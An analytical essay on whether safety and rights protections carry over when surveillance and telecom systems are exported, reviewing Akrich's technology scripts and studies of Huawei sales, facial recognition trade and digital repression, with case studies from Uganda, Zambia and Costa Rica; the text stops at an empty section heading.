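# Do safety and rights norms travel with exported digital infrastructure?

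## What does it mean for a norm to travel with exported technology?

Many governments run policing and public services on digital systems that somebody else designed. A city buys street cameras and their software from a foreign company. A ministry adopts an identity platform first built for another country, or licenses an AI assistant. Suppliers, and the governments that back them, often say that their values travel with the product. At home, these systems operate under protections such as deletion rules, contracts, courts and newspapers that report misuse. When another state runs the system, some of those protections may still hold and others may not.

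A stack is the hardware, software, data, services and operating rules that a supplier delivers together. For a camera network, that means the cameras and servers, the program that stores and searches footage, perhaps a watch list of faces, the engineers on a maintenance contract and the operating manual. The recipient state is the government that buys, adopts or licenses the stack. A norm is a shared rule about how people ought to behave, which others expect them to follow. Safety norms guard against harm from a technology or its misuse, and rights norms protect freedoms such as privacy and speech. One rights norm is that police should not keep records on people they have no reason to suspect.

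A norm alone does not stop anyone. Stopping an officer who wants last month's footage of a neighbour also takes a limit, meaning an obstacle to getting that footage.

### Three kinds of limit

Suppose a company sells a camera network to a city abroad, and the two sides discuss three protections. The software deletes footage after seven days. The contract forbids the city from using the cameras against political opponents. In the company's home country, police need a judge's warrant to search footage for a named person, and the city says it will follow the same rule.

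Automatic deletion is a built-in limit, a restriction that is part of the product. An AI model's trained refusal to carry out certain requests is another. Video software from the Danish company Milestone Systems deletes recordings after seven days by default, according to its help page *Retention time and storage of recordings and investigations (explained)*. But an administrator can change that period or have the program archive old recordings instead of deleting them, according to Milestone Systems' *Storage configuration*.

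The contract clause is a supplier-held limit, meaning one the supplier can still enforce after the sale through a contract, a licence, updates or control of the servers. A recent Milestone Systems licence has a clause of this type, though it covers human rights abuse in general rather than political use in particular. Abusive use ends the licence at once, and the company may also terminate it if its own investigation substantiates a complaint. An earlier version also ended the licence automatically but had no complaint procedure, which left open who would establish that a breach had happened. Both versions make further use unlawful, but the clause does not by itself stop a server from recording.

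The warrant requirement is a local limit, because it depends on the recipient's own laws, courts, regulators, press or civil society. The supplier cannot deliver it. The supplier could make the search screen require a warrant number, but an officer can type any number unless a court checks it.

These limits differ mainly in who can undo them. An administrator with the right password can change the deletion period. The supplier can make the contract clause ineffective by never enforcing it. A legislature can repeal the warrant rule, or a court can ignore it. A limit can also be both built in and held by the supplier, as when only the supplier can change the deletion period, through a remote update. That makes the limit harder for the city to remove.

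### Four checks

A norm travels with exported technology if the limit it sets arrives with the technology, is switched on, lasts, and changes what the recipient does. Each of these conditions needs separate evidence.

| Check | What it asks about the deletion rule | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives | Does the delivered software contain the function? | The delivered version and its manual |
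| Switched on | Did the operator set it to delete after seven days? | Server settings at launch |
| Lasts | Does the setting survive updates, emergencies and new governments? | Change logs, repeat inspections |
| Changes conduct | Do police use old footage less than they otherwise would? | Case files, and a comparison with the time before or with a similar city |

The deletion rule can pass the first check and fail any of the others. The software may arrive with a working deletion function, but the contractor who installs it may set the period to a year because the interior ministry asked for that. The city might instead start with seven days, only for an administrator to lengthen the period after the first large protest and nobody to shorten it again. Or the program may keep deleting everything after seven days, while the police copy whatever interests them to a separate drive on day six.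 An inspector who looked only at the server would then report full compliance.

The evidence also gets harder to obtain further down the table. The first check requires only the delivered software and its manual. The fourth requires access that a police force has little reason to grant, and a judgement about what the police would have done without the limit. If the city's own law already required deletion after three days, for example, the imported rule would pass the first three checks but change nothing. Residents would be well protected, but by the city's law, so the norm would not have propagated.

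The contract clause and the warrant rule tend to fail at other points. The clause is in place once the contract is signed, but it has an effect only if someone at the supplier checks for breaches, and it may expire with the contract. The warrant rule does not apply at all unless the recipient enacts it or already had it.

### Scripts, and a lighting kit that nobody could repair

Sociologists studied this problem in simpler equipment well before governments bought camera networks. Madeleine Akrich's "The De-Scription of Technical Objects", a chapter in Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992), examines what happened to electrical devices that rich countries sent to poorer ones. Designers, she argues, have to guess the skills, tastes, motives and even political prejudices of the people who will use a device, and they build it to suit those guesses. She calls the result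 a script because, like a film script, it sets out a cast, a setting and a course of action. Users may accept the role, refuse it or define a different one, so an analyst has to keep comparing the user the designer imagined with the people who actually use the device.

Her clearest case is a photovoltaic lighting kit made up of a solar panel, a storage battery and a lamp. It began with a French government agency for new energy sources, which an earlier French version of the chapter, *Comment décrire les objets techniques?* (Akrich, 1987), identifies as the AFME. The agency wanted to meet a need for lighting that informants had described as essential in all developing countries, and to help French makers of solar cells create a market. It would give the kits to other governments, so the manufacturers' client was the agency, and the households that would use the lamps took no part in the transaction.

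The manufacturers and the agency both needed a kit that would work whatever anyone did to it, and this requirement shaped the design. The designers chose direct current because converting it to alternating current would have used much of the available power. They fixed the length of the wires because long wires lose power. They chose watertight batteries and non-standard plugs to keep people from interfering with the system. They even left out a separate switch because it might have given people access to the circuit.

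Akrich then went to Africa and watched people use the kit. The wires did not fit rooms of different sizes, and the plugs made them hard to alter. Markets outside the capital did not stock the right fluorescent tubes or the watertight batteries. Users who knew ordinary batteries asked when to add water. The only switch was on the lamp, normally out of reach. The kit ran on direct current, so connecting the positive and negative poles wrongly could damage the equipment. The contractor therefore forbade users to call a local electrician and said he would come twice a year to make repairs. The design allowed for a docile user but not for a technician or a shopkeeper.

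Each decision had made sense in Paris. Akrich admits that before she left, she had not realized the plugs mattered either. The manufacturers had described three components, and a reader could not have told from that description which restrictions the kit would impose in practice.

Solar installations in French Polynesia had a stricter limit. A battery that runs too low wears out early, and the designers did not trust households with a meter to put the battery before their own wishes. A larger system would have cost too much. They chose a regulator that cut off the current when the charge fell too low and restored it only after the battery had recharged. Users found the cuts arbitrary and telephoned the electrician whenever the television went dark in the evening. The electricians who maintained the systems, tired of evening repairs, wired a fused circuit in parallel with the regulator so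 that households could bypass the cut-off and call in the morning. The regulator had arrived, was on, and stayed in place, but it failed the fourth check because it no longer controlled whether the television ran.

Akrich did fieldwork on only a few cases and does not count how many households used the bypass. The regulator also protected a battery rather than a person's rights. Still, her users had very little power over their suppliers. A state that owns the servers and employs the administrators is far better able to rework a script than the Polynesian electrician who bypassed the regulator with a fuse.

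Her study of the electricity grid in the Ivory Coast offers a contrasting case, in which the rules did arrive with the technology. Village land had been collective, and elders allotted it according to need. The authorities made electrification conditional on a permanent division of the land into private plots and public space. Villagers accepted, partly because they wanted electricity and partly because they expected better teachers and health services to follow. In recently built towns, the electricity bill later became the means of collecting local taxes. There was some resistance. Tapping one type of meter would block it and give free current, and in Abobo, a suburb of Abidjan with 66,854 subscribers, the ratio of energy billed to energy supplied fell from 0.93 to 0.87 in a year. The company sent in teams and replaced the faulty meters. The script mostly held, but it was supported by a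 company with staff on the ground, a change in land tenure, and villagers who stood to gain.

### Can an object regulate anyone?

Akrich was partly answering a bolder claim by Winner (1980), who argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that technical arrangements can settle political questions much as legislation does, and can go on doing so for generations. His best-known example is the bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. By his account, the planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses, which kept poor and black New Yorkers away from a public beach. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, the legal scholar Lessig made a parallel argument that software code regulates. The internet's basic protocols moved data without identifying the sender or the content, and so protected free speech in countries whose governments did not want it. He also warned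 against relying on this protection, because people can rewrite code or add an identification system on top.

The main objection is that how a technology is used depends on its setting. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, re-examined the bridges and found that American parkways already prohibited buses and other commercial vehicles, and that several other routes led to the beaches. If he is right, a traffic rule kept the buses off and the bridges' design added little. Joerges concludes that built things get their power from authorization, meaning who has the recognised right to decide on their use, and only rarely from their form.

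That goes further than his evidence. He says that one could demonstrate similar failures of control for almost any physical set-up, but concedes in a footnote that specific examples are hard to give. The lighting kit is evidence against him, since its non-standard plug made a wire hard to extend regardless of what anyone had authorized. The two positions are easier to reconcile if a built-in limit binds people who lack the skill, access or authority to change it. The interior ministry can change how long camera footage is kept, but a resident who walks past the cameras cannot. This is a problem for exported infrastructure, because the party that most needs restraining is usually able to change the limits.

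### Selection and effect

Suppose a government buys a camera network and, two years later, is using it to track journalists. The export did not necessarily cause the abuse, because the government may have bought the cameras when it already meant to track journalists.

Winner gives a good example from the 1880s. Cyrus McCormick II, who made harvesting machines in Chicago, spent an estimated $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines for his foundry while he was fighting the iron moulders' union. Run by unskilled men, the machines produced worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, by which time the union had been destroyed. McCormick had chosen the machines for that purpose and they helped him achieve it, but the same machines might not have harmed the union if their owner had been at peace with his workers. Someone who knew only the dates might wrongly conclude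 that mechanization itself destroys unions.

Researchers call the first part of such a pattern "selection" (buyers who already intend a certain use are more likely to buy) and the second part "effect" (the purchase leads to more of that use than would otherwise have occurred). In an invented example, arrests of peaceful demonstrators rise by 30 a year in cities that buy the cameras and by 10 a year in cities that do not, a gap of 20. If the buying cities had already planned a crackdown that would have raised arrests by 25 without any cameras, the effect of the cameras is 5 and the other 15 is selection. Nobody can observe the 25, so researchers have to estimate it from the trend before the purchase, from similar cities, or from cases where something unrelated to policing, such as a cheap loan, decided who bought.

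A refusal to sell, or a built-in limit that holds, will spare people harm where the technology's effect dominates. Where selection of buyers dominates, a refused buyer may go to another vendor or hire more officers, and the owner of a system with built-in limits will have bought it to do what those limits forbid. Studies of exports by Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, have to separate effect from selection before they can support any claim about cause.

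Selection can also make an exported technology look better for rights than it is. A state that adopts a privacy-protecting identity platform and then respects privacy may have chosen the platform because it already had a data protection law and a regulator willing to use it. Anyone who compares privacy before and after adoption without considering why the state chose the platform will tend to credit the supplier, and the supplier will be tempted to take that credit.

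## Does digital repression rise after a government buys Huawei systems?

Huawei sells governments technology ranging from mobile networks to police command centres. Greitens (2020) describes its best-known surveillance product, Safe City, as a platform that collects and analyses data from criminal records, other government databases and additional sources for a high-tech command centre. By 2019, some 700 cities in over 100 countries had a Safe City system. Members of the US Congress, think tanks and newspapers have accused China of exporting "digital authoritarianism" through such sales. To test that charge, researchers have to estimate whether a buyer represses its citizens online more than it would have without the purchase.

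Digital repression probably does rise in autocracies after they buy Huawei systems, at least in the form of website blocking and internet shutdowns. The evidence that autocracies also monitor social media more closely is weaker. Democracies seem to fare better, but the finding that repression doesn't rise there is less certain than it first appears.

### What the main study counted

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) uses a list of sales from AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese development finance. The list covers 153 Huawei projects worth about $1.6 billion in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. Communications projects make up about 90% of the value and energy projects most of the rest. The median transfer was worth $1.2 million. Indonesia received by far the most, $391 million, including a $300 million credit to a state-owned telephone company.

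Most of the money therefore went into telecommunications, which includes ordinary networks as well as surveillance equipment. Ordinary networks can still serve repression because they generally contain deep packet inspection devices, which examine passing traffic and can block parts of it. Researchers have documented such Huawei devices in 72 countries and their use for censorship in at least 18.

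For their outcomes, Carter and Carter used scores from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project that asks experts to rate political conditions in each country. Four of its questions concern them:

- how often the government blocks websites to censor political information (filtering)
- how often it shuts down domestic access to the internet
- how thoroughly it monitors political content on social media
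- how likely it is to arrest someone who posts political content against its policies

They reversed the scales so that a higher score means more repression.

The study counts a country as a buyer from the first year it receives a transfer above a threshold, and repeats every estimate with thresholds of $250,000, $500,000, $1 million, $5 million and $10 million. Forty countries passed the lowest threshold and 19 passed the highest. The study analyzes autocracies and democracies separately, dividing them at 0.42 on V-Dem's polyarchy index, which rates electoral democracy from 0 to 1. With four outcomes, five thresholds and two groups, there are 40 estimates.

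### Estimating what would have happened anyway

An increase in censorship after a government buys a Huawei network does not show that the purchase caused it. An autocracy that bought a network in 2010 might have filtered more websites over the next five years, but other autocracies may have tightened their censorship in the same period without buying one. Comparing the buyer with the average non-buyer would not isolate the effect of the purchase either, because buyers are on average poorer and more populous and receive more Chinese aid.

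Carter and Carter used a method called generalized synthetic control, which predicts each buyer's scores for the years after its purchase as if it had not bought. In outline it has three steps:

1. Take the autocracies that never received a transfer and find the movements over time that their scores share. One such movement might be a rise in censorship after a wave of protests, large in some countries and barely visible in others.
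2. Use the buyer's scores from before the purchase to estimate how strongly it followed each of these movements. The study requires at least five earlier years.
3. Project the movements forward to predict the buyer's later scores, and subtract the prediction from the scores it actually received.

If the actual score in 2015 is 1.2 and the prediction is 0.8, to take invented numbers, the estimated effect for that country and year is 0.4. The study averages these gaps over all buyers and years. Its model is

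Y_it = β_it · Treated_it + δX_it + λ_i f_t + ε_it

where Y_it is the repression score of country i in year t, f_t stands for the shared movements and λ_i for the country's sensitivity to them. Treated_it is 1 from the purchase onward, β_it is the effect, and ε_it is what remains unexplained. X_it holds other things that might matter, such as protests, coups, presidential elections, national income and access to electricity. The version in the study, known as matrix completion, also learns from the buyers' own years before they bought.

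The method does not require buyers and non-buyers to have been on parallel paths, as a simpler before-and-after comparison would. But it cannot separate the effect of the purchase from the effect of a policy change made at the same time. If a government decides on a crackdown and orders equipment in the same year, its repression scores will rise above the prediction even if the equipment is never used. Controlling for protests and coups removes only part of that risk.

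### The estimates

The estimated effects below are for transfers of at least $1 million, with standard errors in brackets. The values that fit the data are roughly those within two standard errors of each estimate.

| Outcome | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | 0.399 (0.093) | 0.077 (0.052) |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.433 (0.102) | −0.125 (0.135) |
| Social media monitoring | 0.395 (0.165) | 0.203 (0.135) |
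| Arrests for online content | 0.207 (0.077) | −0.180 (0.176) |

V-Dem's units are hard to interpret on their own, so Carter and Carter compare the effects with the gap between the average autocracy and the average democracy. Mean filtering is 0.94 in autocracies, almost exactly Uganda's score in 2021, and −1.28 in democracies, close to the scores of Canada, France and Germany. The gap is 2.22, so a typical purchase, with an effect of 0.399, would move the average autocracy about 18% further from the average democracy.

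Carter and Carter (2024) also give group averages for 2000 in their *Online Appendix*. The effect in autocracies equals about 26% of the gap between those averages for shutdowns, 21% for monitoring and 9% for arrests. The effects take a year or two to appear, and most then hold steady or grow. Ten years after the purchase, the rise in shutdowns equals about 35% of the gap.

In autocracies, 19 of the 20 estimates are positive and statistically significant at the 10% level, the loosest standard the study uses. The exception is arrests after transfers of at least $10 million. For the other three outcomes, the estimate tends to grow as the minimum transfer size rises. For example, the filtering estimate rises from 0.279 at $250,000 to 0.481 at $10 million. This pattern would be expected if larger projects had larger effects, but raising the minimum also reduces the number of countries counted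 as buyers and changes the mix.

### Is there really no effect in democracies?

Carter and Carter find "no clear or consistent evidence" of harm in democracies and put the effects there at about 3% of the gap. That is fair for shutdowns and arrests, where every estimate for democracies is below zero.

The results for filtering are less clear. Four of the five estimates for democracies are significant at the 10% level, and the one for transfers of at least $250,000 (0.140) is also significant at the 5% level. The estimates are small, at 4 to 6% of the gap, but they all have the same sign.

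Monitoring is the bigger problem. The estimate for democracies is about half the estimate for autocracies and would be roughly 11% of the gap in 2000, well above 3%. It is also imprecise, since the data are consistent with values from slightly below zero to about 0.47, a range that includes the estimate for autocracies. If the two groups are treated as independent samples, the difference between them is clear for filtering and shutdowns and borderline for arrests. For monitoring, it is less than one standard error, which is too small to distinguish the two groups.

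The result for monitoring also depends on which countries count as democracies. Carter and Carter repeated the $1 million estimates with other definitions and judged the results essentially the same. For monitoring they are not:

| What counts as a democracy | Effect on monitoring in autocracies | Effect on monitoring in democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Polyarchy of at least 0.33 | 0.210 (0.069) | 0.394 (0.188) |
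| Polyarchy of at least 0.42 (main study) | 0.395 (0.165) | 0.203 (0.135) |
| Polyarchy of at least 0.5 | 0.394 (0.178) | 0.227 (0.169) |
| Polyarchy of at least 0.6 | 0.346 (0.164) | 0.191 (0.200) |
| Score above 0 on Polity, another democracy index | 0.168 (0.063) | 0.368 (0.199) |
| Contested elections and wide suffrage | 0.255 (0.126) | 0.438 (0.242) |

With the line between democracies and autocracies at 0.33, the estimate for democracies is nearly twice the one for autocracies. Lowering the line moves countries that hold real but flawed elections into the democratic group, and the monitoring effect seems to be larger in these countries. The standard errors are large and the comparison countries change too, so this is only a likely reading, but it fits the list of buyers. Of the 20 largest recipients, only Costa Rica has a "Free" rating from the American organisation Freedom House, according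 to Stanford CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*. Few of the large buyers are established democracies with strong courts, where "no effect" would be most plausible.

In a further analysis using a different method, Carter and Carter let the effect of buying Huawei systems in democracies vary with the strength of particular institutions. The estimated effect on monitoring is smaller where the rule of law is stronger. It equals 1.426 − 1.780 × R, where R is a country's rule-of-law score from 0 to 1, so monitoring would rise by about 0.54 in a democracy with a score of 0.5 and would not rise in one with a score above 0.8. The effect is also smaller where freedom of association and protection of journalists from harassment are stronger. The quality of elections makes no detectable difference to monitoring, so a government that voters can remove may still monitor their posts. However,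 countries with good courts differ from others in many ways, and the analysis cannot show that the courts themselves limit monitoring.

### How well the autocratic result holds up

The rise in shutdowns in autocracies holds in almost every robustness check. The rise in filtering is nearly as robust, though it is not significant in an ordinary regression on the previous year's transfers. For monitoring, neither that regression nor the appendix's staggered difference-in-differences model shows a significant effect. The staggered model, which compares changes in buyers with changes in countries that have not bought, estimates an effect on monitoring in autocracies of 0.041, with a standard error of 0.064. A telephone and internet network can deliver shutdowns and filtering directly, but monitoring also takes analysts and working software, which not every buyer has.

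The scores come from experts, and an expert who has read about Huawei's arrival in a country might rate it as more repressive for that reason. To test this, Carter and Carter looked at whether Chinese development aid, weapons and official finance have similar apparent effects. They report no evidence of such effects, but some of their own estimates show them. In autocracies, official finance is associated with more monitoring (0.309) and more arrests (0.186), and development aid with more shutdowns (0.179), all significant at the 5% level. In democracies, weapons transfers and official finance are both associated with more monitoring. Experts may be rating China's partners as more repressive in general, or other Chinese money may have its own effects. AidData recorded the finance as well as the Huawei projects, so the two may also overlap. The evidence on filtering is again the strongest,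 since none of the three has a significant effect on it in autocracies.

A second set of scores, from Freedom House, gives partial support. After transfers of at least $1 million, autocracies lose about 3.2 points on its 100-point scale of internet freedom, mostly because of obstacles to access and violations of users' rights. Its score for limits on content, the closest match to V-Dem's measure of filtering, does not worsen. In democracies, the total score falls by 3.2 points after transfers of at least $250,000 but rises by 1.8 points when the threshold is $500,000 or $1 million. This reversal is probably due to the small sample of just over 300 country-years, compared with more than 1,300 from V-Dem.

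Carter and Carter also tested whether digital infrastructure in general has the same effect, and found no similar effect for internet use, broadband subscriptions or telephone subscriptions. This suggests that something specific to Huawei's projects contributes to the increase in repression. However, the broadband estimates are too imprecise to exclude large effects, and the tests don't compare Huawei with its rivals. Data on Nokia's and Ericsson's sales would be needed to test whether their networks would have had the same result.

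Another check leaves out some of the years before each purchase and tests how well the model predicts them. The prediction errors are not statistically significant, with p-values from 0.43 to 0.95. The appendix also reports an equivalence test, which assumes a sizeable error and requires a low p-value to reject that assumption. Its p-values range from 0.16 to 0.33, too high to rule out a sizeable error. The appendix nonetheless treats high p-values as the desired result throughout.

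Statistical methods can't correct two gaps in the data. Huawei's contracts routinely contain confidentiality clauses, so the comparison group probably includes some Huawei buyers. By design, it also includes countries that bought similar networks only from ZTE, Huawei's main Chinese competitor. Both problems pull the estimates towards zero, which is why Carter and Carter call theirs lower bounds. But if contracts are more likely to become public where journalists are already investigating surveillance, the known buyers will be unusually repressive, which will push the estimates up.

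The records also lack detail on what Huawei delivered. Carter and Carter use a project's price as a stand-in for its content, although a rural phone network and a police command centre can cost the same. Greitens counts only integrated policing platforms and leaves out cities that merely bought cameras, because the two differ so much. Carter and Carter's estimates are therefore averages over very different goods, and cannot show whether Safe City systems do more harm than the rest, or whether any product arrived with a built-in limit that somebody then switched off.

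### Who buys surveillance AI, and when

Facial recognition is a narrower product with a more obvious use in policing. In the April 2025 version of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman compile a database of international facial recognition deals from 2008 to 2021. They first found 313 deals in the 1,300 sources behind a Carnegie Endowment report on AI surveillance. They then searched company websites and news reports with a text-analysis program, had people check the results, and repeated the search for 2,878 surveillance AI firms from a financial database. This produced 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China was the exporter in 250 of them and the United States in 215.

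The database covers only publicly announced deals, and the value is known for about one in twenty. It includes sales to private companies as well as to governments. The statistical analysis covers the 100 largest economies, of which 48 are mature democracies and 52 are autocracies or weak democracies.

Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, but this holds only relative to their imports of other advanced technology, such as robots and drones. In absolute terms they sign fewer deals, averaging 8.5 per country against 18.2 for mature democracies. After adjusting for economic size and distance from suppliers, they are about as likely as mature democracies to have a surveillance AI link with any given exporter.

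Countries differ more clearly in where they buy surveillance AI. After the same adjustments, an autocracy or weak democracy is about 22 percentage points more likely than a mature democracy to import it from China. American exports do not lean towards autocracies and weak democracies in this way. Three American companies (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced restrictions on sales of this type, the first in 2018, but these do not explain the contrast, because American exports leaned even more towards mature democracies before 2018.

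The two studies seem to disagree about whether autocracies buy more. Carter and Carter find that Huawei sold more to countries that had larger populations, lower incomes and more earlier Chinese aid. Excluding Indonesia, nearly 70% of the value went to autocracies, but regime type no longer predicts sales once they account for the other factors. They measure the value of Huawei's projects, mostly in telecommunications, up to 2017, while Beraja and colleagues record whether a country bought facial recognition from any Chinese firm up to 2021. Both findings can be right, because nearly every government wants a cheap phone network, while facial recognition appeals more to some governments than to others.

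The timing of purchases matters more for the claim about cause. Beraja and colleagues find that autocracies and weak democracies are 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to make a Chinese surveillance AI deal in a year when political unrest is one standard deviation higher. They find no increase in the years just before or after, none in mature democracies, and none for American surveillance AI. The estimates are only just significant, and the measure of unrest is broad, including news reports of demands, disapproval and investigations as well as protests and violence. If the pattern is real, these governments buy when they already have a reason to repress. This selection effect would make surveillance AI look more harmful than it is in any simple before-and-after comparison.

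This also casts some doubt on Carter and Carter's estimates, but the doubt is limited. Their model controls for protests and recorded acts of repression, and they found no link between coup attempts and Huawei sales in the following year. A government that needs to deal with protesters this month is also unlikely to respond by buying a telephone network.

Beraja and colleagues then examined election quality, using an index that covers matters such as harassment of the opposition and media bias. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest saw a larger decline in election quality between 2005–2007 and about 2020. The researchers say that a move towards tighter control may have led to both the imports and the decline, and they do not claim that one caused the other. Two further results support their caution. Arms imports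 from China rise with unrest in a similar way, and imports of American surveillance AI during unrest are associated with a decline of about the same size, although that estimate is less precise. The American result suggests that governments seeking more control can buy surveillance AI from more than one country.

They also suggest that surveillance AI may help keep such regimes in power. One of the 21 heavy importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 light importers. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 11% of the time.

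### Does a "Chinese model" come with the equipment?

Gagliardone (2020), in *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, disputes the broader claim that China is spreading its own way of running the internet. He argues that Chinese finance has not made African recipients more authoritarian. He finds that the Chinese government has mostly supported what its partners asked for, in democracies such as Ghana as well as in autocracies, and that its censorship system developed through two decades of trial and error, which makes it hard to export. Huawei and ZTE advertise Chinese cities as proof of what their products can achieve, but the results abroad have been less impressive. Huawei projected that its system in Islamabad would reduce violent crime by 15%, but after a dip in 2016, crime was 33% higher by the end of 2018.

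Gagliardone's main example is Ethiopia, which received $3.2 billion of the $6.8 billion that China lent for communications in Africa between 2000 and 2016. Yet the US National Security Agency had trained Ethiopia's intelligence services to intercept communications, and the country's spyware came from European firms. Gagliardone remarks that an Ethiopian spy might have used American training and European software to collect data from a Chinese-built network. Ethiopia then freed its press and began to open its telecommunications market under Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed.

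This is good evidence against blaming repression on a single foreign actor, but weaker evidence that the network did no harm. The reforms came under a new leader, more than a decade after the first big loan, and in the intervening years the government spied on journalists and opponents abroad. The opening did not last. War broke out in the Tigray region in November 2020, and most of the region had no internet service for the next two years. Gagliardone compares trends and cases but does not estimate what recipients would have done without Chinese loans.

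Newer work has not settled the dispute. Carter and Carter have published their data, but no independent replication of their results seems to have appeared. *Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, argues that researchers substantially overstate China's export of digital repression, but it studies protest in the recipient countries and so bears only indirectly on filtering or shutdowns. In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies in Britain published a survey of urban surveillance in 11 African countries. According to *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Surveillance in 11 African Countries* (Shinn, 2026), the survey found a chilling effect on citizens and journalists. But the journalist Nyabiage reports that Chinese companies had supplied all 11 countries, so the survey has no country without Chinese equipment for comparison.

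Gagliardone's argument conflicts with the statistics less than it seems to. A government can use a Huawei network to block more websites without adopting a Chinese model, and he expects abuse to be more likely in authoritarian states. He also describes how new equipment tends to extend whatever is already in place. In wealthy South African neighbourhoods, for example, private camera networks with Australian and Israeli software were already disproportionately flagging black people as potential threats. A contract with the Chinese camera maker Hikvision then helped expand the system but did not determine how it worked.

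## Why is the same surveillance equipment limited in one country and abused in another?

Cross-country averages combine very different buyers. The Washington research centre CSIS, in *Watching Huawei's “Safe Cities”* (2019), counted 73 Safe City agreements in 52 countries. Of these agreements, 71% were in countries that Freedom House rated "partly free" or "not free", and the other 29% were in freer ones.

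The cases differ mainly in whether anyone outside the security services learned of a system in time and had the power to stop it. The equipment and its supplier also matter, because they determine how much a government can do with the staff and skills it has.

### The tapping function and the warrant

The US Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telephone companies to have equipment for lawful interception, which means copying a suspect's calls or messages to the police under legal authority. European countries have similar rules. Manufacturers build this function to common technical standards and sell it worldwide.

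A tap normally takes three steps. An officer obtains authority, usually from a judge. The telephone company enters the target's number in a management system. The network then sends a copy of the traffic to a police monitoring centre. The judge's decision is the main protection, and it is the only step that needs no equipment. The American act adds a second protection by requiring an employee of the company, who can ask to see the court order, to intervene before a tap on its premises can start. If a company gives the security service a direct connection to the network, nobody outside the service has to see an order.

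Siemens, the German engineering group, sold a monitoring centre to Bahrain. In 2011 Bloomberg reported that interrogators there had beaten the activist Abdul Ghani al-Khanjar while reading to him from transcripts of his own text messages. Bloomberg traced the capability to the Siemens system, citing two people with direct knowledge of the installation. In Germany, courts limit such surveillance, and Siemens could not export that oversight with the equipment. German police need a court order for such a tap. In an emergency a prosecutor can order one, but it lapses unless a court confirms it within three working days.

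Surveillance equipment can arrive without the means of auditing its use, because that safeguard may be an optional extra. Vodafone's Greek network used switches made by Ericsson of Sweden. A software upgrade in 2003 added a tapping function, but Vodafone had not bought the management system that orders taps and records them. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) describes how intruders later activated the function with hidden software and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. The intruders were not the Greek police, so the case is weak evidence of how a recipient state behaves.

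### Uganda and Zambia

In May 2018 Uganda signed a $126 million Safe City contract with Huawei. Parkinson, Bariyo and Chin (2019), reporting for the *Wall Street Journal*, found that the government paid $16.3 million up front and financed $104 million with a loan from Standard Chartered, a British bank. The plans included a command hub linked to more than 5,000 cameras with facial recognition.

The operation that drew attention to Huawei's role relied on access to encrypted messages rather than on the cameras. Unnamed Ugandan security officials gave reporters this account. In December 2018, officers were listening to the opposition politician Bobi Wine's phone calls but could not follow his coded slang. A police commander passed on a presidential order to get into his encrypted messages. Six officers tried for days with spyware and failed, then asked Huawei technicians who worked in the same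 offices, and the technicians got in within two days. The messages named 11 lawmakers who were due to appear at a concert, and police surrounded the venue and arrested dozens of people.

Uganda had received the spyware in early 2017, not from Huawei, and five Israeli government technicians had trained officers to use it. The *Journal* found nothing special about Huawei's network that made the operation possible, and no evidence that executives in China knew of it. If the officials' account is right, Huawei contributed the skill that the officers lacked. Their inexperience had been an accidental limit on surveillance, protecting Wine's messages until two days of technical support overcame it.

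Uganda's Regulation of Interception of Communications Act of 2010 requires a warrant from a designated judge and obliges telephone companies to make their networks tappable. On paper, this is much the same arrangement as in countries where the warrant rule works. But according to the officials, the order came from the president, and their account mentions no judge.

Other institutions could not easily step in either. The Ugandan digital rights group Unwanted Witness found that parliament did not know the terms of the Huawei contract or how the government had awarded it. According to the group's *Surveillance State*, there was no privacy impact assessment of the camera project, and people harmed by it had no means of redress.

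In Zambia, officials told Parkinson and colleagues that two Huawei experts helped find the bloggers behind an opposition news site in April 2019. The experts reportedly used another company's spyware to locate the bloggers' phones and stayed in contact with the police until the arrests. The telecoms regulator ran a cyber unit from its own data centre, where about half of the 40 staff were Huawei employees, according to two officials there. Zambian law, too, required a judge's order for interception.

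Huawei rejected the report as "unfounded and inaccurate". It said an internal investigation had cleared its employees and that it had neither the contracts nor the capabilities for such work. It also said it had never sold a Safe City in Zambia or done business with the cyber unit. Xu Klein's *Huawei denies helping governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents* reports that a lawyer's letter to the newspaper called the article unfair to Huawei's "legitimate business activities". Both governments also denied the allegations, according to SecurityWeek's *Uganda, Zambia Deny Huawei Helped Spy on Political Opponents*.

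The Zambian denial is hard to reconcile with the ruling party's own statements. The party had announced on Facebook that police and Huawei experts had tracked the bloggers down, and its spokesman told the reporters that the telecoms regulator worked with Huawei against "fake news". These on-the-record statements are evidence, although a party might exaggerate its reach to frighten critics. For Uganda, the reporters had unnamed officials, internal police documents that named the engineers, and screenshots of Wine's chats. Both accounts are credible, though no court has tested either.

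### Costa Rica

Costa Rica, the one "Free" country among Huawei's 20 largest customers, shows how a government can lose a dispute over data access. In February 2020, President Carlos Alvarado issued a decree that gave a data analysis unit in his office access to confidential information held by public institutions. Legislators and the press objected at once, and he repealed the decree within days. Prosecutors searched the presidential offices and seized electronic devices, while the Legislative Assembly set up a commission of inquiry.

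The dispute tested Costa Rica's institutions. It concerned a unit that worked with records ministries and agencies already held, not a Huawei network or camera, so it does not show that Costa Rica brought a Chinese surveillance system under control.

The unit had been working for the president for more than a year when the decree appeared in the official gazette, and the strongest reaction came only after that. Prosecutors and legislators could act quickly because the president had published what he wanted to do. In Uganda, both the contract and the order to read Wine's messages were secret.

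### Serbia

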